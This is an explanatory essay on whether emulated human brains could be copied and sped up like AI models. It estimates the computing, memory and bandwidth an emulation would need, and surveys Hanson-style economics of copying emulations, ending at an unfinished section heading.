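# Would emulated humans share AI's copying and speed advantages?

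## What brain emulation is and why it is offered as an answer to AI's advantages

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a brain in software. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would. Nobody has yet done this faithfully for a human or any other animal. People have discussed the idea, often informally called "uploading", for decades. One reason for their interest is that a human mind running on a computer might gain some of the advantages that AI systems have over biological people.

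AI has those advantages because it is software. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Its owner can load the file onto as many machines as the budget allows, where each running copy, or instance, works separately, and can move it to faster chips as they come out. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a large case, in which the company set AI agents to work on whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the standard equations of fluid flow. Agents are instances of a model that can run code and message one another. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first of them. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write.

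If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in about a century of round-the-clock labour, and each would have written some 40 tokens a second, perhaps ten times as fast as a person talks. OpenAI moved agents onto the problem as the run went on, so the century is a ceiling and the writing speed a floor. The way the staff managed the agents is as telling as the totals. Nearly 100 agents had first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then pulled agents off other problems, handed them that solution as a starting point, and partway through replaced the model behind them with a better-trained version. All this costs money. OpenAI executives put the bill in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). (The controversy is about credit for the mathematics,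 not the size of the run.)

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a near-future system that could run as millions of copies on the computers used to train it. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world might slow it down.

A biological person can do none of this. Education, drugs or an implant might make someone a better thinker, but the result is still one person. Each additional worker has to be raised, which according to Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, takes nine months of gestation and then two to three decades before productive work begins, and costs American parents $216,000 to $252,000 over the first 18 years. The speed of thought is also limited by nerve fibres, which carry signals at 75 metres per second or less,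 millions of times slower than signals in a wire.

### The reply and its premises

Proponents of brain emulation would answer AI's advantages by moving humans onto digital hardware as "uploads." In an early version of this argument, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected uploads to run at many times the speed of ordinary brains and to be productive enough that investors would pay to create them. Sotala groups uploads and AI together as "digital minds" and says that both can run fast and be copied. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* concludes that a single uploaded brain, copied and sped up, could become a vast population of very fast thinkers.

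More recent advocates have AI safety in mind. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion of one researcher's plan to upload people before 2040, presents uploading as an alternative both to slowing AI down and to making safety researchers more productive, since the same researchers would run faster. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that emulated people would narrow the gap in power between humans and AI while keeping human values, but concedes that AI systems would have every advantage of digital people and others besides. A company, Eon Systems, now has this aim, which it states in the title of *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. Its listed advisors include Hanson and Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the field's best-known roadmap, which readers of either writer may want to bear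 in mind.

Spelled out, the reply is an argument with five premises:

1. A person's abilities depend on processes in the brain that a computer can reproduce.
2. The reproduction would be software.
3. Software can be copied, and it can run faster on better hardware.
4. A human emulation can exist soon enough to matter.
5. Running one would cost little enough to be worth doing.

If all five premises hold, emulated humans would share AI's advantages in copying and speed, but the premises need different kinds of support. An emulation would be software by definition, so it could be copied. Being software doesn't guarantee that it could be sped up, because some programs run faster on more hardware and others barely do. Engineers can measure which kind a brain model is. They can also estimate its running cost from the number of calculations and the price of chips. The arrival date has to be forecast,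 and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo, puts it well after human-level AI. The premises can also fail separately. An emulation that never ran faster than a brain could still be copied a thousand times, given a thousand times the hardware.

Much of the claim that a computer can reproduce the relevant brain processes is testable. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap from a 2007 workshop in Oxford, breaks the claim into smaller assumptions. Brain activity must be computable, or at least any uncomputable part must have no effect on behaviour. Scientists must be able to model the brain's components accurately, though they need not understand how the whole produces thought. Someone must also be able to build a computer big enough to run the emulation.

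Whole brain emulation depends most on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that the particulars stop mattering below some level of detail. A physicist can predict how a laser beam grows and decays without following each atom in the laser. This doesn't work for a turbulent fluid, because small disturbances keep feeding into large ones. If brains resemble lasers in this respect, a model can leave out the finer detail, but Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence.

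Biologists have objected that this underestimates the difficulty. The blog post *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012) questions whether anyone can preserve the chemical state of brain tissue, or record every complex component in it, and points out that science could not then model a nematode worm of 959 cells. It complains that philosophers and computer scientists had turned "an immense and physically intractable problem into an assumption". If scale separation holds, an emulation would not need a complete chemical record. But scale separation was an assumption in 2012, and it still is. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list which biological details a faithful emulation needs among the field's central unsolved problems. They propose to settle this in worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, where researchers can hope to measure almost everything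 and then test which details a model can omit.

### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from the 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

The roadmap also defines this formally. If x(t) is the state of a brain at time t and I is its inputs, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its behaviour is an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own rule F for changing state and its own rule G for producing outputs. The model simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Under a strict reading, no model could meet even the weaker standard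 for long, because three connected neurons are enough to produce chaos, in which tiny differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such an emulation would still diverge from the original brain, but only as the brain's own behaviour might have diverged if its noise had been different.

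Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Learning the diary better would not fix this, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

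An imitation of this kind is software, so it is already fast, cheap to run and easy to copy. If imitation were enough, nobody would need to scan a brain. The case for emulation is that people value a particular scientist or adviser for how that person would handle a problem nobody has met before, and the diary model is weakest on such problems.

A model can be an emulation without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, or fidelity, as a separate quantity to be measured against recordings and behaviour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons lists the minimum ingredients: the wiring between neurons, the activity that runs through it, some of the other cell types and chemical systems such as hormones, and the rewiring that activity causes. No existing model has all of them.

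### A human brain or a particular person

Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success in brain emulation. A modest success would be a model that shows brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep. A generic human emulation would rank higher. It would have the full range of normal human behaviour and a normal capacity to learn, but would not be modelled on any particular person. An individual emulation would also keep most of the memories and skills of the scanned brain. At the next level, an emulation could do every task in some human job. At the highest level, people who knew the original person could not tell whether that person or the emulation was answering them.

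The difference between a generic and an individual emulation matters a great deal for copying. OpenAI's 10,000 agents were useful because the model behind them already knew mathematics. A generic emulation would presumably have to learn mathematics first, as a student does. Making a thousand copies of an experienced researcher would require an individual emulation, and so a scan that captures whatever in the brain tissue stores the researcher's knowledge.

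The roadmap's top levels concern whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Both questions matter a great deal to anyone thinking of being scanned, and to how others should treat the emulation, but they are separate from what work it could do. Sandberg and Bostrom set them aside, as do Zanichelli and colleagues. The roadmap finds that no level up to doing a human job seems to depend on strong metaphysical assumptions.

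### From tissue to running software

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and about 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. When enough input reaches a neuron within a short time, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its fibre and releases chemicals at its synapses. Those chemicals make the receiving neurons more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and the brain learns by changing those strengths and, more slowly, its wiring. This capacity for change is called plasticity. A connectome is a full map of a brain's neurons and synapses.

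Making an emulation takes three steps, starting with a scan of the brain. In the standard method, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain.

The next step is to turn the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and estimates a strength for each. The model also needs rules for how neurons respond to input and how synapses change over time, which no single scan can supply. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the scan to the stored numbers of an artificial neural network, which are useless without a program that specifies what to do with them. Wiring alone leaves too many of the model's values undetermined, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues count recording activity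 in living brains as a core part of the work.

In the last step, a computer runs the model by applying the rules repeatedly, in tiny time steps, while a simulated body and surroundings supply sensory input and respond to movement.

How well a computer can do this depends on its processing speed, memory and memory bandwidth. Processing speed is the number of arithmetic operations it completes per second, measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). Memory holds the current state of every neuron and synapse. Memory bandwidth is how fast data can move between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. A chip with too little bandwidth spends most of its time waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall. A large brain model also has to be spread over many chips, and a spike on one chip may have to reach neurons on hundreds of others, so the links between chips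 matter too.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia chip, is fast enough to run the model but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding it would take four to seven such chips. For the human brain, even the required computing speed is uncertain. The range that Sotala takes from the 2008 roadmap runs from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of ten million.

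## How much computing a faithful emulation needs

The range is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from modelling the brain as a few hundred software modules (level 1) to modelling its quantum states (level 11). For levels 3 to 10, they estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at normal speed. They multiplied the number of things the model tracks by the operations per update and the updates per second.

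| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population network | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes, each synapse's state | 10^18 | 8 × 10^15 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 | 10^16 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^18 |
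| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 10^19 |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 10^27 | 10^20 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit | 10^30 | 10^21 |
| 10. Single molecules | Every molecule's position | 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 |

These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and the level 4 figure contains an error. Its factors are 10^15 connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) notes the inconsistency. The thousandfold jump to level 5 comes mostly from the choice to model every synapse with its own small compartment of cell membrane.

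An informal poll at the 2007 workshop put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6, which gives the range of 10^18 to 10^25. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, though mature ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. Some participants thought capturing an individual brain would take at least level 5. The poll is weak evidence about what the biology requires, because it only recorded opinions and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended.

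### Matching the brain's tasks is cheaper

Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do everything a human brain can do by any method, whether or not it emulates the brain. The estimate was that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Taken at face value, the 10^15 figure is 10,000 times lower than the corrected requirement for level 4.

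Much of the evidence comes from counting signals. If 170 trillion synapses each receive about one spike a second, and a computer uses six operations to process each spike, the total is about 10^15 operations a second. Carlsmith finds values from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible for estimates that start from the brain's mechanisms. He compares these with estimates scaled up from artificial systems that already do roughly what the retina or the visual cortex does, and with a physical upper limit based on the brain's energy supply.

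Matching the brain's performance on tasks takes less computing than emulating it, because only the relation between inputs and outputs has to be right. Carlsmith compares estimating that amount to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough for a new one. The new bridge can use fewer bricks if it has a better design, but an emulation has to rebuild the old bridge. Its engineers can leave out a mechanism only if the brain's behaviour doesn't depend on it, and they can't substitute a better method of their own, because the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

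The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s estimates the computing needed for an AI as capable as a person. Carlsmith explicitly leaves personal identity out of the target, so the figure shouldn't be read as the computing needed to run a particular person. It also assumes adequate memory and bandwidth, which are the more demanding requirements for emulations.

### Two reference models

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated how much computing is needed to run two models that keep the brain's wiring. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each represented by a single voltage that rises with input and otherwise falls back towards its resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. Each neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. Each synapse delivers a pulse of current that rises and falls along a fixed curve called an alpha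 function.

The richer model uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium passing through channels in the cell membrane produce a spike. It divides each neuron into five compartments, so the dendrites, the branches that receive input, can have a different voltage from the cell body. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which repeated firing depletes a synapse's limited resources and rest restores them.

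The cost of the richer model for a human brain follows from a few multiplications, if the computer advances the model 10,000 times a second:

- A synapse takes 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second. For 170 trillion synapses that makes 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
- A neuron takes 345 operations per step, or 3.45 million a second. For 86 billion neurons that makes 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
- The total is 1.39 × 10^19 FLOP/s, of which synapses account for 98%.

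The estimate of the computing needed for neurons looks reasonable. It works out at 690 operations per millisecond for each compartment, which is within the range of a few hundred to well over a thousand that Zanichelli and colleagues report for Hodgkin–Huxley models. Synapses account for most of the computing because there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron.

For the same reason, simplifying the neurons saves very little computing. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons needs about 10^19 FLOP/s, hardly less than the richer model. Both figures agree with the corrected level 4 estimate. They are far below the level 5 estimate because the richer model has 430 billion compartments in total, while the roadmap assumed 10^15.

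### From operations to chips

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how many Nvidia H100 chips the richer model would need. The calculation is in the appendices, and the author says the AI model Claude wrote most of them, so each step is worth redoing, though most of the steps hold up.

An H100 reaches its headline speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s only on its tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. AI models consist largely of such blocks, but a brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a brain model has to use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which run at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At that speed, an emulation that needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would take about 209,000 chips for the arithmetic.

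Storing the model in memory requires fewer chips. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes), which fits on 34,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The neurons add only about 7 terabytes.

The plan fails because it needs too much memory bandwidth. The computer has to read all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second, or 27 million terabytes a second. One H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second, so reading alone would take nine million chips, and writing the new values back would add to that. The memo supposes that clever data placement could cut the number tenfold, to 900,000, but offers no support for that factor. Updating one synapse takes 8 operations and 16 bytes, or half an operation per byte, while an H100 can perform about 22 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Its arithmetic circuits would therefore be idle about 98% of the time.

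Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second makes nearly all of those updates when no spike has arrived. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and calculates all the decay in its state since the last spike at once. That takes about 100 operations per spike. At one spike a second, each synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, which is 800 times fewer. At three spikes a second, it needs about 270 times fewer.

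The saving for the whole brain is much smaller. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron's voltage changes continuously, so the program still has to update every neuron at every step. Those updates take 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total can't fall by more than a factor of 47. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a drop of several orders of magnitude even for the richer model, which exceeds this limit for a human brain. The memo's allowances for irregular memory access and for sending spikes between chips reduce the saving to a factor of 31 to 35 at one spike a second, and 18 to 23 at three. The memo's central value of 25 is reasonable, though its optimistic value of 50 is slightly above the limit of 47.

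The large savings from event-driven programs appear only in comparison with a program that processes every synapse at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that event-driven programs would be about as fast as ordinary ones, but their ordinary program already includes most of the saving, because it updates only the neurons at each step and processes a synapse only when a spike passes through it. With N neurons that each fire F times a second through p synapses, an event-driven program makes F·N·p updates a second. Their ordinary program, with steps of length dt, makes N/dt. For F = 1, p = 10,000 and dt = 0.1 milliseconds, both make 10,000 updates per neuron a second.

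Storing numbers at lower precision, in 16 bits instead of 32, doubles the chip's speed to about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The memory needed for each synapse falls only from 16 bytes to 10, because the address of the receiving neuron still needs 32 bits. Some quantities, such as a voltage very close to the firing threshold, may also need 32 bits.

Neither reference model includes long-term plasticity, without which an emulation can't form lasting memories. The memo adds it at this point, doubling both the arithmetic and the memory per synapse before applying the savings. Recalculated, the chip counts are:

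| Limit | H100s if every synapse updates at every step, no long-term plasticity | H100s with event-driven updates, 16-bit numbers and long-term plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 9,000 |
| Memory capacity | 34,000 | 44,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 9,000,000 | 12,000 to 36,000 |

Two entries in the right-hand column differ from the memo. The memo gives 5,000 chips for arithmetic because it counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, once as fewer operations and once as a faster chip. The error doesn't change the number of chips needed, because memory capacity requires more chips than arithmetic does.

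The bandwidth entry matters more. Even with event-driven updates, which the memo treats as solving the bandwidth problem, one spike a second through every synapse means moving 11 petabytes a second. Scattered access achieves only 10 to 30% of a chip's rated speed, so this takes 12,000 to 36,000 chips. At three spikes a second the count triples, and bandwidth could again require more chips than memory capacity does.

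The memory entry may also be too low. If the plasticity variables must stay at 32 bits, each synapse takes 26 bytes and the model needs 55,000 chips.

Most synapses are weak and a few are strong, so a program could save memory by deleting, or pruning, the weakest. Without pruning, the memo's model takes up 3.5 petabytes and fits on about 44,000 chips, which the memo rounds to 40,000. Its central case shrinks the model to 2 petabytes, which fits on 25,000 chips, rounded to 20,000. Its optimistic case shrinks it to 1 petabyte, which fits on 12,500 chips, rounded to 10,000. The memo's range for one emulation running in real time is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents.

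The lower half of that range is shaky because the optimistic case removes about 70% of the synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works without them. The risk seems greatest for an emulation of a particular person, whose memories may depend on many weak connections. Without pruning, and with cautious precision, the calculation gives 44,000 to 55,000.

Schons's estimate of about 20,000 chips for a human brain does not independently confirm the central case. The numbers match because Schons assumes much faster chips and the central case assumes much less arithmetic. Schons uses the simplest neurons, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 FLOP/s, so each chip would have to sustain 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, more than seven times the general-purpose speed of an H100. At the H100's actual speed, the same model would need about 150,000 chips.

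In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips. The neurons had an average of 600 synapses each, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Even with these simplifications, the model ran far slower than a brain.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

Chip makers have improved arithmetic much faster than memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, those rates compound to factors of about 240, 10 and 5.

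Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 had 41 teraFLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, has 1.74 exaFLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes, which is 42,400 times the speed and 540 times the memory. A forecast based on computing speed alone will therefore predict affordable emulations too early. The roadmap's dates account for separate trends in processing and memory, but not for bandwidth.

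On paper, El Capitan, an existing supercomputer, could already hold one event-driven emulation with long-term plasticity and no pruning, at either precision. Machines of its class typically cost about $600 million.

Because memory determines how many chips are needed, using chips with more memory reduces the number. The 2-petabyte central case would fit on about 7,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, though bandwidth might then become the limit.

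Hardware designed for spiking networks avoids some of this by keeping memory beside the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, one such system, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 Hala Point systems to hold as many neurons as a human brain has, but more than 1,300 to hold as many synapses. Software is behind as well. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain-modelling programs for ordinary chips still lack event-driven operations.

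### What the reference models leave out

Both models include only neurons and fast-acting synapses. Adding a missing feature could take little extra hardware or a prohibitive amount, depending mainly on whether it adds something to every synapse. One extra 32-bit variable per synapse takes 0.68 petabytes, the memory of 8,500 H100s.

Long-term plasticity is one example. Some learning rules need very little arithmetic because they act only when spikes occur, but a rule that tracks the calcium level inside each synapse needs more. The memo puts the extra arithmetic at 1.5 to 3 times, or about 5 times if calcium needs an update every millisecond. Memory roughly doubles in either case. The figure of 44,000 chips already includes this.

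Glia, the brain's support cells, may also take part in processing information. The brain has about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, roughly as many as neurons. If each needed as much computation as a five-compartment neuron, they would add 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which would take only 2,300 more chips. That increase would be negligible for a program that updates every synapse at every step, but it would nearly double the arithmetic of an event-driven one. Glia would add much more computation if they adjusted each synapse separately.

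Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that spread through tissue and change how many neurons respond at once. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest tracking these diffuse signals on a grid. They give a count of 1.4 × 10^18 for cubes 10 micrometres across, but a 1.4-litre brain holds only 1.4 × 10^12, a million times fewer. Storing the concentrations of ten chemicals in each cube would then take 56 terabytes, the memory of about 700 chips. That is relatively little, but storing how each synapse responds to the chemicals may take much more.

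The computing requirement could be much larger if an emulation has to model chemistry inside the cell. Lasting changes in neurons involve gene expression, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not know whether a model could reproduce every form of plasticity without it. If an emulation has to track a hundred substances in each of 10^16 compartments, as at level 6, memory alone would require 12.5 million H100s. At 10,000 updates a second, the arithmetic would require 150 billion. Slow chemistry might need only one update a second, reducing that to about 15 million, which is still hundreds of times the event-driven estimate.

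Simulating the body and its surroundings takes little computing compared with emulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate on the order of 10^14 FLOP/s for a complete body and several times that for an environment convincing to all the senses. Eight H100s could supply about that much computing in total. Early emulations could manage with a cruder body and environment.

These figures exclude the computing needed to build the model. Fitting its parameters to recordings could take a great deal, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

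### How complicated is one neuron?

The figure of five compartments per neuron is also a guess. Zanichelli and colleagues think that two to five are enough in many situations, but warn that very detailed models may need hundreds. The number of compartments has little effect on the total computation in a program that visits every synapse at every step. In an event-driven program, however, neurons account for most of the arithmetic, so the total rises almost in proportion to the number of compartments. At 100 compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would need 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 46,000 H100s, slightly more than memory requires. At 500 compartments, they would need about 230,000.

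Researchers have begun to measure this complexity by training artificial neural networks to imitate single neurons. If a small network can predict when a neuron will fire, the neuron's behaviour is fairly simple. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), a thesis, applies the method to detailed computer models of cortical cells. A network with a single hidden layer could imitate a large cortical neuron with its full dendritic tree, as long as its synapses had only AMPA receptors, which respond simply to the transmitter. Real synapses often also have NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the local voltage as well as the transmitter, so inputs that arrive close together can strengthen one another.

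In *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, Aizenbud, Yoeli, Beniaguev and colleagues (2026) turned the method into an index of functional complexity. They trained the same three-layer network on each of 24 neuron models and scored how well it predicted spikes. The index is 0 when the network's score is a near-perfect 0.999 and rises to 1 when the score drops to 0.9. By this measure, human neurons were significantly more complex than rat neurons. An earlier version of the study, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the density and nonlinearity of the NMDA receptors. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), reviewing models of human cortical cells, likewise describe dendrites with many working compartments.

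This counts against the models that need the least computing, and against assuming that a neuron model good enough for a rat is good enough for a person. It doesn't show that an emulation needs hundreds of compartments per neuron. The networks imitated computer models of neurons, not living cells, and some of what makes a neuron hard to imitate may not affect what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a review which found that models with few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, with the possible exception of some nonlinear processing in dendrites, which is what the newer studies examine.

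The imitating networks don't obviously reduce the computation either. Passing signals between three layers of 128 units takes at least 65,000 operations per prediction. At one prediction per millisecond, that is about 19 times as much computation as the five-compartment neuron needs, although tensor cores would handle this kind of arithmetic well.

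## Copying an emulated person and running copies in parallel

Running a copy of an emulation is expensive, but storing and starting one are not. For example, an emulation with long-term plasticity and no pruning needs 3.5 petabytes of memory, which fills about 44,000 H100s.

A stored copy is a 3.5-petabyte file. At around $20 per terabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping it costs $70,000 a month.

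To start the copy, engineers load the file into a second set of 44,000 chips. Each chip receives 80 gigabytes, or 640 gigabits. If each chip has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network link, as is common in AI data centres, and all the links work at once, the transfer takes 1.6 seconds. A more detailed emulation would take no longer, because it would occupy more chips and so have more links. Sending the file to another site over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link takes more than 19 hours.

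Once started, the copy occupies its chips for as long as it runs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes a price of $2 per chip per hour. At that price, running the copy costs $88,000 an hour, more than storing it for a month. Sotala points out that the number of digital minds depends mainly on how much hardware is available to run them.

### Why another AI instance costs less

AI companies can usually run another instance of a model without adding a whole new set of chips. A deployed language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change while it runs, so one set in memory can serve many conversations at once. In *Inference economics of language models*, 13 chips running Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, handle 136 conversations at once at 16 bits per weight, and 4 chips handle 90 at 4 bits per weight.

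Each conversation still needs its own memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B fills about 42 gigabytes, while the model's weights take up 140. The cache can outgrow the weights, as *KVComp* (2025) notes, and in this case it would do so with four conversations of that length. The 13 chips would have room for about 21 conversations of that length. Newer designs need much less memory. DeepSeek-V3's cache, for example, is 57 times smaller per token than it would be with the standard design.

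An emulation learns by changing its synapses, so two copies that have done different work have different synaptic values, and each needs its own memory. Copies of an AI system that kept adjusting all its weights as it worked would also need separate memory, because they could no longer share one set of weights.

### Could emulations share memory?

Engineers might narrow the gap by freezing the copies or storing only the differences between them. No published estimate seems to cover either idea, so the figures here are rough calculations based on the reference model.

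A frozen emulation, meaning one without long-term plasticity, would form no lasting memories, but many copies could share one set of connections, as AI instances share weights. In 16-bit form, each synapse takes 10 bytes. If six of those bytes store the synapse's address and strength, which stay fixed, and the other four store how far recent firing has depleted it, each extra copy would need 0.68 petabytes, the memory of 8,500 chips instead of 44,000.

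At that point memory bandwidth becomes the limit. A model like Llama uses every weight for every token, so a chip can read a weight once and apply it to all the conversations it is handling. Emulations doing different work would rarely use the same synapse at the same moment. If a neuron fires once a second and the program takes 10,000 steps a second, a spike in one copy has about a one in 10,000 chance of coinciding with a spike from the same neuron in another. Each copy therefore needs its own memory reads, which take 12,000 to 36,000 chips. Freezing the synapses would leave each copy with amnesia and cut the hardware per extra copy by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.7.

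Storing only the differences between copies works well for copies that aren't running. AI servers already do something similar. *Jenga* (2025) describes how requests that begin with the same text, such as several questions about one long document, can reuse a single cache. If a day's work changed 1% of an emulation's synapses (an illustrative figure), a file of the changes would need about 26 bytes for each of the 1.7 trillion changed synapses, or 44 terabytes in total, which is an eightieth of a full copy.

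Running copies would gain much less from sharing data. The variables that track recent firing and plasticity change with nearly every spike, so most of them would differ between copies within seconds. The copies could share only the addresses and the unchanged strengths, about 1 of the 3.5 petabytes, and each extra copy would still need about 31,000 chips.

### Training one person and copying the skill

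Copying would still be valuable at close to full price, most obviously because it duplicates experience. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) analyzes the economics of a world full of emulations, or "ems", assuming that they are cheap and that AI is less than halfway to human ability when they arrive. AI is already past that halfway point. He told Gizmodo that one could train a single emulation to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies. If the training took 20 years and an employer made only 1,000 copies, that would be about a week of training per copy.

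Hanson adds that employers would want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary little, since they could train many copies and duplicate the one that turned out best. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how experimenters could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next round and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, though Shulman expects most such changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. A trial with a thousand copies at $88,000 an hour each would cost $88 million an hour, so experiments on this scale would have to wait for much cheaper hardware.

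The same logic favours a few people over everyone else. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagine a worker who is 0.1% better than the next best and is willing to be copied any number of times. Every employer in the field might then choose that worker. Hanson calls all copies of one original human a "clan", and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Owners would keep adding copies until wages fell to within about a factor of four of hardware costs.

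Stored copies would also serve as backups. After a hardware failure, engineers could restart an emulation from its last saved state, losing only the memories formed since. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time. For an emulation running at human speed, saving every five minutes would produce 288 files a day, or about an exabyte (a million terabytes) if each is complete. At present prices, saving this often would make sense only if the owner kept just a few of the files or stored only the differences between them.

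### Copies made for a single task

Hanson describes a "spur", a copy that starts work at the beginning of the day and retires or ceases to exist by the end of it. He expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy, often in tasks of about an hour. *Book Review* (2016) quotes a passage that attributes this length to fatigue, since mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute and recovers with rest at 1% a minute. The review gives the example of a surgeon who is saved after one full night's sleep. The hospital loads a copy of the rested surgeon for each shift, deletes it when it tires and loads another.

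Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. This is roughly what removing sleep and leisure would save, since an emulation that works 8 to 12 hours in every 24 uses its chips productively only a third to half of the time. Shulman expects a severalfold gain on tasks that take under an hour. If the owner saved an emulation's state regularly, they could pick the moment when it worked best and start every copy from there. For a longer job, the owner could take a new snapshot once the emulation had learned the background, then split the job among copies of that snapshot.

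A spur's memories are lost when it ends, so the next copy benefits only from what the spur wrote down. Spurs also couldn't easily be frozen emulations, because a surgeon, for example, has to remember how the operation began.

### Copies that act as one

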